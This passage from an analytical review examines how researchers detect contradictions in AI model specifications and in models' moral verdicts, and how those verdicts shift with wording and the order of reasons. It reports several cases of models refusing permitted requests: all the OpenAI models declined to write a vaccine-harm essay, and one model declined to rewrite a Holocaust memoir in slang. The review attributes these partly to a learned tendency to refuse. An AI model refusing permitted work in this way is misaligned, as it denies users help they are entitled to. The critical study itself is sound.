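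### How far to trust the judges

All of these results rely on the three model judges, which often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means the judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

The kappa of 0.42 follows from other figures in the paper. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%, an average of 40%. Two judges who each flagged a random 40% of answers would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. On average, each pair of actual judges agreed 72% of the time. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, or (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42. These figures imply that all three judges agreed on only about 58% of answers.

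This makes the main result depend heavily on how the researchers combine the judges' ratings. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Under this rule, different judges can object to different answers, so there may be no single reading of the specification under which all five fail. Requiring all three judges to object would give a figure no higher than 9.7%. The finding that all five models fail more often as disagreement rises is probably more reliable than any of these percentages, because the same judges rated all the scenarios.

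Zhang and colleagues examined cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification, not from careless reading. In one case, a user asked an OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis for friends on social media, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant because the specification allows a model to push back politely, as a conscientious employee might. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because users may have their own material transformed even when it is sensitive. Both principles are in the specification, and a human reader could reasonably agree with either judge.

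The judges' disagreement is thus some evidence that the specification is ambiguous. But when the judges agree that every answer fails, the researchers treat this as evidence that the specification is contradictory. When the judges accept every answer but the answers differ, the researchers conclude that it is not detailed enough. Because all three results count against the specification, the method needs an independent way to tell when the specification is fine. For example, people could read a sample of scenarios and decide whether any answer would comply. Zhang and colleagues discuss individual examples but report no precision figure from such a check.

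### Faulty document or faulty models?

Even if the judges are right that all five answers break the specification, the models may have missed an answer that complies. The researchers' argument assumes that five very different answers cover the options well enough for at least one to comply if compliance is possible. This assumption can fail in the pricing example, where one answer can score high on fairness and another low while both break a rule that requires neutrality. The scores differ widely, but the compliant answer lies between them, and the procedure doesn't search for answers that none of the models gave.

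The five models also come from one developer and probably share much of their training. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that models from the same family share biases, so they may agree about a document even when it is ambiguous. For the same reason, they may all fail on a document that is not contradictory.

Zhang and colleagues' own data include a likely example. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation because models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion under the specification. It contains a similar example, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. The researchers see a tension between this openness and the principle of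 factual accuracy. But if the tobacco example resolves this tension, as they suggest, writing the essay would have complied with the specification, and the models simply failed to do it. A tendency to refuse such requests, learned in training, would explain why they all failed in the same way.

Another explanation is that contested questions are harder for every model. The judges flagged at least one of the five OpenAI answers in 23.9% of random scenarios, compared with 82.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If each model is more likely to break the specification on contested questions, all five will break it together more often, even if the specification is consistent.

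Testing each principle on its own can help separate these explanations. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* comes close to this by splitting OpenAI's specification into 197 separate requirements and testing models on them over several turns of conversation. If a model breaks a requirement when no other principle applies, a conflict between principles cannot be the reason. In their summary of the stress tests, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot conclude that gaps in the specification are the only cause of the differences they found. They also note that the values came from conversations with Claude, and that Claude models did most of the measuring of disagreement.

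Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a conflict in a specification. Models may disagree because their training or ability differs, and they may all handle a real conflict in the same way, so that no disagreement appears. Outsiders also do not know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model.

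Their alternative is to have a model examine the text directly. Claude Opus 5 read groups of related rules from the August 2026 version of the Model Spec, all of the same rank. It could report a conflict between two rules only if it described a situation where both apply, argued that no response could satisfy both, and explained why nothing in the surrounding text resolved it. Two human reviewers confirmed 5 of its 13 reports.

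One of the five involves a rule that models must operate within applicable law and another that they must tell the user when they leave something out for legal reasons. If a country required an omission and also banned any mention of it, a model could not obey both rules. The example does not depend on any assumption about how models behave. The two rules are still consistent by Marcus's test, because a model can follow both in a world without such a law. The conflict is of the same kind as the defence lawyer's, and a developer would still want to know about it before such a law is passed.

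### Dilemmas from novels, checked by a solver

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind looked for conflicts in fiction and checked them with a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true. They wanted dilemmas with no easy compromise, to train a small model to argue about ethics. They had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, read *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* in chunks. For each dilemma it found, the model summarised the situation and translated both the situation and the two conflicting duties into formulas.

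Write P for the facts of the situation, D₁ for "the first duty is fulfilled" and D₂ for "the second duty is fulfilled". A dilemma passed if the solver confirmed three conditions:

1. P and D₁ can both be true.
2. P and D₂ can both be true.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true.

Take the man in *Les Misérables* who steals a loaf for his sister's starving child. P states that the child is starving and that the man has no legal way to get food. D₁ states that if the child is starving, he steals the bread, and D₂ states that he does not steal it. He can do either, but not both, so the dilemma passes. (The version of this example in the researchers' prompt also lists the theft among the facts. That makes D₂ impossible, so it would fail the second condition.)

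Of the 185 dilemmas that Gemma extracted, 156 passed. For each of these, the solver established that no action fulfils both duties, which the stress tests could not do. But this holds only for the formulas, since the solver does not take the novel as input. Gemma wrote both the dilemma and its encoding, so if it missed a way out that the story allows, such as asking a neighbour for food, the formulas would omit it too.

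The researchers' instructions also made the third condition easy to meet, because they told Gemma to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible and suggested encoding one as the negation of the other. Any pair written this way satisfies the third condition, whatever happens in the novel. The high pass rate therefore partly reflects how well Gemma followed instructions. The check does seem to remove some weak examples. In a batch of 130 dilemmas that a model invented without using a novel, 101 passed, and in 20 of the 29 failures the two duties were compatible.

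Moral conflicts are also easier to find in novels than in a specification, because novelists put them there on purpose and often have their characters discuss them. Specification writers try to keep conflicts out, so those that remain tend to be ones that careful readers missed.

Passing the check also does not make a dilemma a contradiction. That would require principles about obligation, which the formulas lack because they describe what the man does, not what he ought to do.

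The formulas also cannot express that one duty outweighs another, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge. The clash between a coffee date and a child's emergency would meet all three conditions, even though almost everyone knows which to choose.

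## Reported contradictions that are not contradictions

Many false reports of contradiction start with a small misreading. Someone may believe that lying is usually wrong but that lying to comfort a dying parent is fine. These beliefs are compatible, but a model that overlooks the word "usually" will report a contradiction. It will make a similar mistake if it treats a rule of thumb such as "keep your promises" as having no exceptions.

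A model may also confuse "permissible" with "obligatory". Someone can think it fine to leave all their savings to their sister and equally fine to leave them all to famine relief. These views would conflict only if "fine" meant "required". Or the model may overlook a morally relevant difference. Someone can consistently be willing to cancel a promised coffee with a friend to finish some work, but unwilling to cancel a promised lift to the friend's chemotherapy for the same reason.

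Sometimes the wording of the user's request makes the error more likely. A user who writes "Find the contradictions in my moral views" implies that there are some, and any of these misreadings will give the model one to report.

### Translating moral answers into logic

In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum report contradiction rates of up to 78% in language models' moral answers. Several of the misreadings above contributed to their results.

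They tested whether a model stays consistent when it reasons in the style of one school of moral philosophy. They used four scenarios:

- Someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is out shopping.
- A library manager has to choose between busy branches and smaller ones.
- A hospital director funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
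- Company policy requires a manager to dismiss an employee who is remorseful and in personal difficulty.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts for each of three schools of ethics: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. Each prompt contained a description of the scenario, an argument typical of the school and the question "Is this morally correct?" The researchers gave the 36 prompts to three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

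Gemini agents and human annotators then translated the 108 answers into modal logic, which adds symbols to ordinary logic for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers compared each model's three answers for the same scenario and school in pairs, which also gave 108 comparisons.

The 78% comes from nine of those comparisons, all for the dementia scenario with deontological prompts. The researchers reported a contradiction in seven of them: two of GPT-OSS's three pairs, all three of Llama's and two of Mistral's three. Across the whole study, the results tables add up to 19 reported contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18%.

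### The dementia answers

In none of the seven pairs did a model approve of the lie in one answer and condemn it in the other. Llama ended each of its three answers by listing what the morality of the choice depends on. In one it named motivations and consequences. In another it named the need to weigh honesty against harm, along with long-term consequences. The translation turned these into two formulas:

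1. The choice is correct if and only if B, where B is "motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision".
2. The choice is correct if and only if C, where C is "one ought to weigh honesty against harm and consider the long-term consequences".

It follows that B is true if and only if C is true, which requires only that they are both true or both false. Nokhiz and colleagues object that B and C do not mean the same thing, because B describes a fact and C an obligation. But statements with different meanings can be true in exactly the same cases. If a shop is open if and only if its lights are on, and also if and only if its door is unlocked, then its lights are on exactly when its door is unlocked, which is no contradiction. Likewise, both formulas hold if the choice is correct and B and C are both true.

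All 16 formulas for Llama's three answers can be true at once, if the mother hears the lie and not the truth, the lie is not a straightforward violation of the duty to tell the truth, and every other condition in the formulas holds. A logic solver would have found this case immediately. The translation into formulas was also doubtful, because "depends on" does not mean "if and only if". Llama was listing relevant considerations, and two such lists can differ without contradicting each other.

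Mistral's two pairs are not much stronger evidence of contradiction. In one, the formulas make it obligatory to respect the mother's right to the truth, and possibly obligatory to tell her the truth. The researchers call this a clash, but anything obligatory is also possibly obligatory. In the other pair, Mistral mentioned a universal duty to tell the truth in one answer and made the morality of the lie depend on individual values in the other. That could be a real conflict, but Mistral ended the answer about the universal duty by saying that the right balance depends on individual circumstances and values, so the two answers reach much the same conclusion.

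GPT-OSS wrote in one answer that a strict Kantian would condemn any lie, and in another that Kantian ethics can allow a lie to someone who cannot process the truth. The researchers treated these as the same ethic, in effect dropping the word "strict". Even then, the formulas contradict each other only if Kantian ethics applies, and GPT-OSS was describing that view without adopting it. It defended the lie in both answers. The other GPT-OSS pair relies on a similar step, an explicit assumption that "strict deontology" is analogous to Kantian deontology. One of the formulas also makes it contradictory to lie while having a duty to tell the truth, although people can break their duties.

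### The library answers

With a utilitarian prompt, Llama described funding the smaller, rural library branches as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". The translation includes a formula that makes this funding obligatory. In another answer, Llama wrote that favouring the busy branches could be considered "morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective. The researchers took this to mean that favouring them is permissible. They reported a contradiction because an option cannot be permissible if an incompatible one is obligatory.

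The contradiction disappears if "justifiable" means "permissible" in both answers, as it normally does. "Morally correct" is harder to interpret because it can mean "the only right choice", but the phrase comes from the question, so Llama may only have been answering yes. In the other answer, Llama was describing what a utilitarian might think, and it went on to favour meeting the needs of all branches.

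The prompts also contained different facts. In one, the researchers stated that people near the rural branches had no alternative and would gain more than city users. In the other, they stated that an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian could therefore have given opposite answers to the two prompts.

This problem affects much of the study. Nokhiz and colleagues say that the three prompts for each school differ only in surface phrasing, but in one utilitarian prompt about the dying mother, telling the truth has no long-term benefit, while in another, she could discover the lie and suffer far more. The question "Is this morally correct?" also refers to the lie in some prompts and to telling the truth in others, so "yes" to one and "no" to another can express the same view.

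Some of the other reported contradictions appear only if the model's hedging is ignored. Llama wrote that dismissing the employee may be seen as unjust, and elsewhere that putting company discipline first may be seen as justifiable. Both are true if people disagree. In the virtue ethics example, Llama said in one answer that dismissal may be the only correct option at a company that values strict adherence to its rules, and in another that it is crucial to explore alternatives first. A manager can explore alternatives and then dismiss the employee. The paper presents this pair as a worked example of a contradiction, but its results table records none for Llama in that scenario.

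### What the study still shows

Some of the models' verdicts do change. When a utilitarian prompt mentioned the financial ruin of the employee's family, GPT-OSS answered that keeping the employee could be morally correct, given proper safeguards. It answered that the company should dismiss the employee when another utilitarian prompt mentioned a possible breakdown in discipline. Both effects could occur in the same case, so a consistent adviser would consider both, whichever one the user mentioned. Llama similarly described putting the dying children first as questionable in one answer and "morally correct" in another.

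The method also missed some changes. With deontological prompts about the library, Llama favoured the busy branches in two answers and an even split in the third, yet the table records no contradiction. The formulas are compatible because the even split is justifiable in one and less defensible than the alternative in another. But a library manager asking for advice would have received opposite recommendations.

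GPT-OSS also reversed itself between deontological and utilitarian prompts, which the researchers did not compare. It defended the lie when the prompt contained a deontological argument against telling the mother the truth, but recommended telling her the truth when the argument against doing so was utilitarian.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance may explain some of these reversals. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that these three small models' moral advice varies with the argument in the prompt, though it does not give a usable estimate of how often they contradict themselves.

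### Why a low false-alarm rate can be too high

Even a much more accurate detector would report many spurious contradictions if it compared every claim with every other. Suppose someone writes down 50 moral statements, which form 1,225 pairs, and 10 of those pairs truly conflict. Suppose also that a model catches 90% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of compatible pairs, which is about the rate at which Claude 3 Sonnet did so in Gokul and colleagues' tests on sets of documents. The model would report about 9 real contradictions and 61 spurious ones.

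| | Pairs | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly conflicting | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Compatible | 1,215 | 5% | about 61 |

Only 9 of the 70 flags are correct, a precision of 13%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. Contradictions like the one about factory-farmed meat are even harder because they involve three claims. Fifty statements form 19,600 sets of three, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce nearly a thousand false reports.

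Fifty statements form 1,225 pairs, so even a low error rate would produce many false reports. If a model wrongly flagged only one compatible pair in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would still report at least one contradiction to about 71% of people who submitted 50 consistent statements.

The calculation somewhat overstates the number of false alarms, because most of the pairs would concern unrelated subjects, such as tax evasion and visiting one's grandparents, and a model is unlikely to see a conflict there. If it compared only 200 related pairs, including all 10 real conflicts, the same rates would give about 9 correct flags and 9 or 10 false ones. But related claims are also the easiest to misread, so the false-alarm rate among them may be higher.

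Comparing pairs is also slow. Gokul and colleagues point out that 20 documents form 190 pairs, so they gave the models each whole set at once. This leaves fewer separate chances for a false alarm, but a model that reads 50 statements together can still misread any of them.

False alarms also distort estimates of how often models contradict themselves. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) asked three models 230 pairs of questions on subjects such as finance and health. Each pair had one positively framed question and one negatively framed question. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled 19% to 25% of the answer pairs contradictory.

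The meaning of those percentages depends on how often Llama mislabels compatible answers as contradictory. Suppose a model judge catches 90% of real contradictions and flags 20% of all pairs. If it wrongly flags 5% of compatible pairs, about 18% of all pairs are really contradictory, but if it wrongly flags 15%, only about 7% are.

### Measured false alarms

Few studies seem to have measured false-alarm rates for moral claims, so most of the evidence comes from other material. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) includes a small test on database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 7 of 15 correct queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 5, and o1-preview flagged 1. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's own reasoning model flagged none.

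A model can raise few false alarms without missing more real errors. DeepSeek's reasoning model caught 89% of the defective queries, against 85% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the test included only 15 correct queries, so the differences in false alarms between models were not statistically significant, and a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true rate as high as 20%. To establish a rate below 1%, a tester would need about 300 correct examples without a false alarm.

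Stories are closer to moral views because their contradictions often depend on something the text leaves unstated. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) created plot holes by joining the beginning of a story to a later part that a model had rewritten to negate an earlier fact. They pointed out the altered lines to GPT-4o, asked whether these created a continuity error, and kept only the cases where at least four of five answers were yes.

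A majority of the human readers then accepted only about 70% of those cases as real plot holes, although GPT-4o had reported them in nearly all of its repeated attempts. Its task was also easier than finding a contradiction unaided, because it already had the location to check.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the flawed stories from unaltered ones. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models did little better than guessing. About half of those stories were sound, so a score near 50% means a model reported plot holes in sound stories almost as often as in flawed ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

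### Prompts that presume an error

A prompt can also tell a model how many errors to find. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors according to a human annotator. Some prompts asked whether the text had errors. Others stated that it had errors, or gave an exact number, which was sometimes two too high or two too low.

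Raising the stated number by four led GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The two Gemini models hardly changed their counts, but they also reported too few errors with every prompt.

In one example, GPT-4o found one genuine error in a passage that contained four. When the prompt stated that there were six, it repeated that one, invented five more, and still missed the other three. Four of the invented errors were nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A user who asks for "the five biggest contradictions in my moral views" may likewise get five because the request specified that number.

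Telling a model only that a passage had errors made much less difference. It raised the counts of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 0.6 each and had no statistically significant effect on the other four models. The small effect is mildly reassuring about requests that presuppose a contradiction without giving a number. However, every passage contained errors, so Yang's experiment does not show what happens when the presupposition is false.

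Wagner's tests give more reason for concern, because an instruction to check premises led a small model to challenge many sound questions too.

False alarms still occur when the prompt is worded neutrally. When asked only whether the text had errors, GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 more per passage than the annotator marked. The annotator marked an average of 4.9 errors per passage, so at least 60% of GPT-5.4's reports matched nothing on the annotator's list. Some of these may have been errors the annotator missed, or single errors GPT-5.4 split into several. But the excess is large enough to suggest that GPT-5.4 also reported things that did not need correcting.

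### Reducing false alarms

Yang recommends neutral prompts by default. For moral views, that means asking whether the statements can all be true, rather than which ones conflict, and offering "no contradiction" as an acceptable answer. Letting the model report tensions separately also helps, because otherwise it has to either call a tension between honesty and kindness a contradiction or leave it out.

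A tester can then check whether the model is responding to the supposed conflict. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language skills, instructs contributors to correct a faulty sentence and ask the model about it again. If the model still reports an error, that is a false alarm. The same check works for the claims about meat. Replacing "buying factory-farmed meat is permissible" with "buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" makes the three claims consistent. A model that still reports a contradiction is wrong about the new set, and its earlier report may have been right only by luck.

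A second model can remove many of the first model's false alarms if the two make different mistakes. In the example with 50 statements, suppose a second model with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate reviews the 70 flags. If its errors are independent of the first model's, about 8 real contradictions and 3 spurious ones remain, and precision rises from 13% to 73%. If it repeats half of the first model's false alarms, about 30 spurious ones remain, and precision is only 21%.

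Ahuja and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the plot holes that other models reported. Their earlier result with GPT-4o suggests that asking the same model repeatedly has limits, because it can make the same mistake five times. A model from another developer is probably a better choice, though models can share a tendency to read moral rules too strictly.

Human reviewers can also mistake false alarms for real contradictions. When Gokul and colleagues checked the contradictions planted within one document or between two, their annotators marked 84 of 100 examples as contradictory. The researchers then re-examined the other 16 and decided that those were contradictory as well. They may have been right, but reviewing only those 16 could raise the total but not lower it. A fairer review would also include some of the 84, without telling the reviewers how the annotators had marked each example.

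The most direct remedy is to ask the model, before it reports a contradiction, to describe one situation in which all the statements are true. If it succeeds, the statements are compatible as worded. This check would have shown that Llama's dementia answers were compatible, for example. Failure is much weaker evidence of a contradiction, since the model may have missed the right situation. Xie and colleagues built a similar search into their audit of OpenAI's specification, and human reviewers still rejected most of the reported conflicts.

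A model can also explain away a real contradiction. It could make the three claims about meat consistent by reading "permissible" as "legal", but the speaker probably didn't mean that. Only the speaker can settle the question, so a model that finds a reconciling reading should ask about it. If the speaker answers "no, I mean morally permissible", the contradiction is real.

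## How models' moral verdicts change with wording, viewpoint and order

Someone asking a model about a family quarrel might mention the other person's faults first or last, and might ask "Was I wrong?" or "Am I at fault?" If such choices change the verdict, two people with the same problem can get opposite advice without any morally relevant difference between their cases.

Researchers test whether presentation affects a model's moral verdicts by changing how a dilemma is presented while keeping its facts the same. The results mean little if the new presentation also changes the moral question, or if researchers haven't measured how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated.

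### Early tests

For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice, which has 687 scenarios with one clearly better action and 680 without. They asked about each scenario in six ways, using three question templates and two orders of the possible actions, and scored how much each model's choices varied across the six.

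They scored uncertainty separately from sensitivity to wording, as Libert and colleagues later did. Some of the 28 models' answers seemed uncertain even in clear scenarios because their choices changed with the wording, while other models' answers were uncertain with every wording.

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) used a model to write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. They put these to 11 models, restated each answer as a rule of thumb about right and wrong, and measured how similar the rules were. The highest score was 0.681. Two answers can reach the same verdict through different rules, so this score is not the share of verdicts that were stable.

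### Retelling Reddit conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva directly measured changes in models' verdicts. They took 2,939 conflicts from a forum where people ask whether they were "the asshole" and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, alter each post in several ways. The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as unusually warm weather.

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, slightly less than the average noise floor. But the noise floor is based on three runs per conflict, so it overstates how often a single identical rerun would flip a verdict.

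To estimate by how much, suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a conflict, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Three runs do not all agree with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability p(1 − p)(1 + 4p(1 − p)), which is between one third and two thirds of the first probability. The third column of this table applies that range to the published floors.

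| Model | Noise floor (three runs) | Flips expected from one more identical run | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

On this estimate, surface edits affected every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3, but only by about 1 to 6 percentage points. Part of that effect may be justified, because not every edit was trivial. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

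Together, the two viewpoint rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which is far too many to be noise. One rewrite called the narrator "the main person" and flipped 27.3%. The other kept the narrator as "I", removed the Reddit slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative, but the second rewrite flipped verdicts without changing the perspective.

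The instructions and answer labels changed too. For the original posts, the researchers told the models they were judging a forum post and offered labels such as "You're the Asshole". For the rewrites, they did not mention Reddit and offered labels such as "At fault". These labels differ slightly in meaning, so a consistent judge could give different answers. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday during a hard week is at fault but probably isn't an asshole. The models may also have learned from Reddit how the forum tends to rule, and imitated it only when the prompt followed the forum's format.

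A better test of viewpoint would compare the two rewrites with each other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report only how often the verdict on each rewrite differs from the verdict on the original. Those rates are 27.3% and 21.3%, so the two rewrites must have received different verdicts on at least 6% of conflicts. The true figure could be much higher, because two verdicts that both differ from the original can also differ from each other.

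A flip matters more to the person asking when it changes whether they were to blame. Across all the altered posts, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest only changed whether someone else shared the blame or the credit. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's. The most stable verdict was that only the other party was at fault.

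The researchers also added single sentences meant to sway the models, and these flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." On average, sentences like this one made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

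It is debatable whether a model should ignore such sentences. A narrator's confidence does not change what happened, but it may be weak evidence of how fairly they are telling the story. Another added sentence, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", is plainly relevant, so the 10.8% is not a rate of inconsistency.

### Asking for the verdict differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the story alone and changed how they asked for a verdict. They requested the verdict before the explanation, requested the explanation first, or moved the instructions into the system message, which developers use to tell a model how to behave. On a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, any two of these methods agreed only 67.6% of the time. (They also tried giving no instructions, which produced many answers with no clear verdict.)

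The models differed in which change affected them more. On unaltered posts, moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 21% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 13% of Claude's. The instructions in the system message also had slightly shorter definitions of the labels, so some of the effect of moving the instructions may come from wording.

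Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking for a verdict matters more than anything they changed in the stories. The comparison is not quite fair, because they tested the way of asking on 1,200 posts chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally between four categories. In the full set, more than half of the models' verdicts blamed only the other party, which is the most stable category. The sample therefore contains many more borderline conflicts, and its noise floor, which they don't report, is probably higher. The way of asking clearly matters, but it is uncertain how much more it matters than changes to the stories.

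Thinking before answering barely made the models' verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three methods 67.8% of the time without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3, the model it was built on.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) made a similar comparison in May with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios with its thinking mode off, or at its lowest setting, and again with it on. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs in both modes.

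Madur concludes that these models are much more robust to paraphrase than earlier work suggested, but ten pairs are too few to show this. The confidence interval on each score extends about 20 percentage points either way. At the 7.5% rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits, a model would change 0.75 verdicts in ten pairs on average, so scores of nine and ten would be expected even without any improvement. Even a model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all paraphrases would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

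Turning thinking on changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts across the 100 scenarios. Repeating the same prompt three times produced different verdicts on up to 7 scenarios, so little of this change is clearly due to thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed only 1% of its verdicts, but it used an average of only 33 thinking tokens. Qwen3.5 used an average of 2,639 and changed 9%.

### Putting the reasons in a different order

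Suppose someone is buying supplies for a charity event and can only afford goods made in sweatshops. The low price is a reason to buy them, and the working conditions are a reason not to. The order in which the person mentions these reasons shouldn't matter.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with 48,000 simulated conversations. They took 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about risky decisions that an AI agent might face. For each, they wrote a reason for an action and a reason against it. The simulated user gave the reasons in either order, in one message or in two, and finally asked, "So what do I do?" With two messages, the model replied to the first reason before it saw the second.

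The researchers also varied whether the user stated a view and whether the user later added something new. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) each answered 60 versions of each dilemma. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated every answer from −1 (firmly against the action) to 1 (firmly for it). Two people checked its ratings on a sample of answers. They gave exactly the same rating as the model 86% of the time and agreed with each other 94% of the time.

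Presenting the reasons in the opposite order reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons between two messages reversed it in 10% to 24%. Both ranges are hard to interpret without knowing how often the recommendation would change if the same conversation were repeated. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, and although they set the models to vary as little as possible, they acknowledge that some variation remains.

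Some of the reversals may also reflect different facts. In two fifths of the conversations, a model wrote a new consideration to oppose whatever the tested model had just advised. If the tested model favoured buying the goods under one ordering and opposed it under the other, the new considerations would differ too.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of an order effect than their number, because random reversals would cancel out on average. All four models leaned towards whichever reason came last. When the reasons came in separate messages, the odds of a more favourable rating were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high if the reason for the action came second. On average, the lean also appeared in conversations where the user added nothing new. When both reasons were in one message, the odds were at most 1.1 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant for any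 model.

Users can therefore avoid this effect most simply by putting all the considerations in one message. Some reversals may remain, because a model could still give more weight to the earlier reason in some dilemmas and to the later one in others.

A model has some reason to lean towards the second message. Someone who is advised to buy the cheap goods and replies "but they come from sweatshops" seems to be objecting, and a good adviser might infer that the objection matters a lot to them. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that order can signal the user's view. Still, the user ends by asking what to do, not what they already think, and both conversations contain the same reasons for and against. None of the conversations had more than about five exchanges, so they don't show what happens over an hour of discussion.

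People show order effects too. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers and other people to judge pairs of hypothetical cases. One pair described saving five people from a runaway vehicle, either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. Participants who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects persisted when they asked participants to reflect before answering, and even among philosophers who said they were experts on such cases.

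These experiments changed the order of whole cases, whereas Tennant and colleagues changed the order of reasons within one case, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared. The human results show that people who understand moral arguments well can still be swayed by order. A person who uses a model to check their views may therefore already have been swayed by order, and the model could then add an order effect of its own.

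### Irrelevant stories and small talk

Results differ more sharply across studies when researchers add irrelevant material. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that such material could shift moral choices by more than 30 percentage points, but it made almost no difference in the conversations that Tennant and colleagues studied.

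Shaw and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where some experiments have found that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question the experiments' validity. They preceded each dilemma with a short personal story about something like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They removed stories about extreme events, like a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

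The largest shift was in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on clear-cut MoralChoice scenarios such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Putting an unpleasant story before the question lowered its average probability of choosing the moral action by over 30 points. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, and the difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was only about 10 points even in the model where it was largest. So most of Llama's shift came from having any story before the question rather than from the story's mood.

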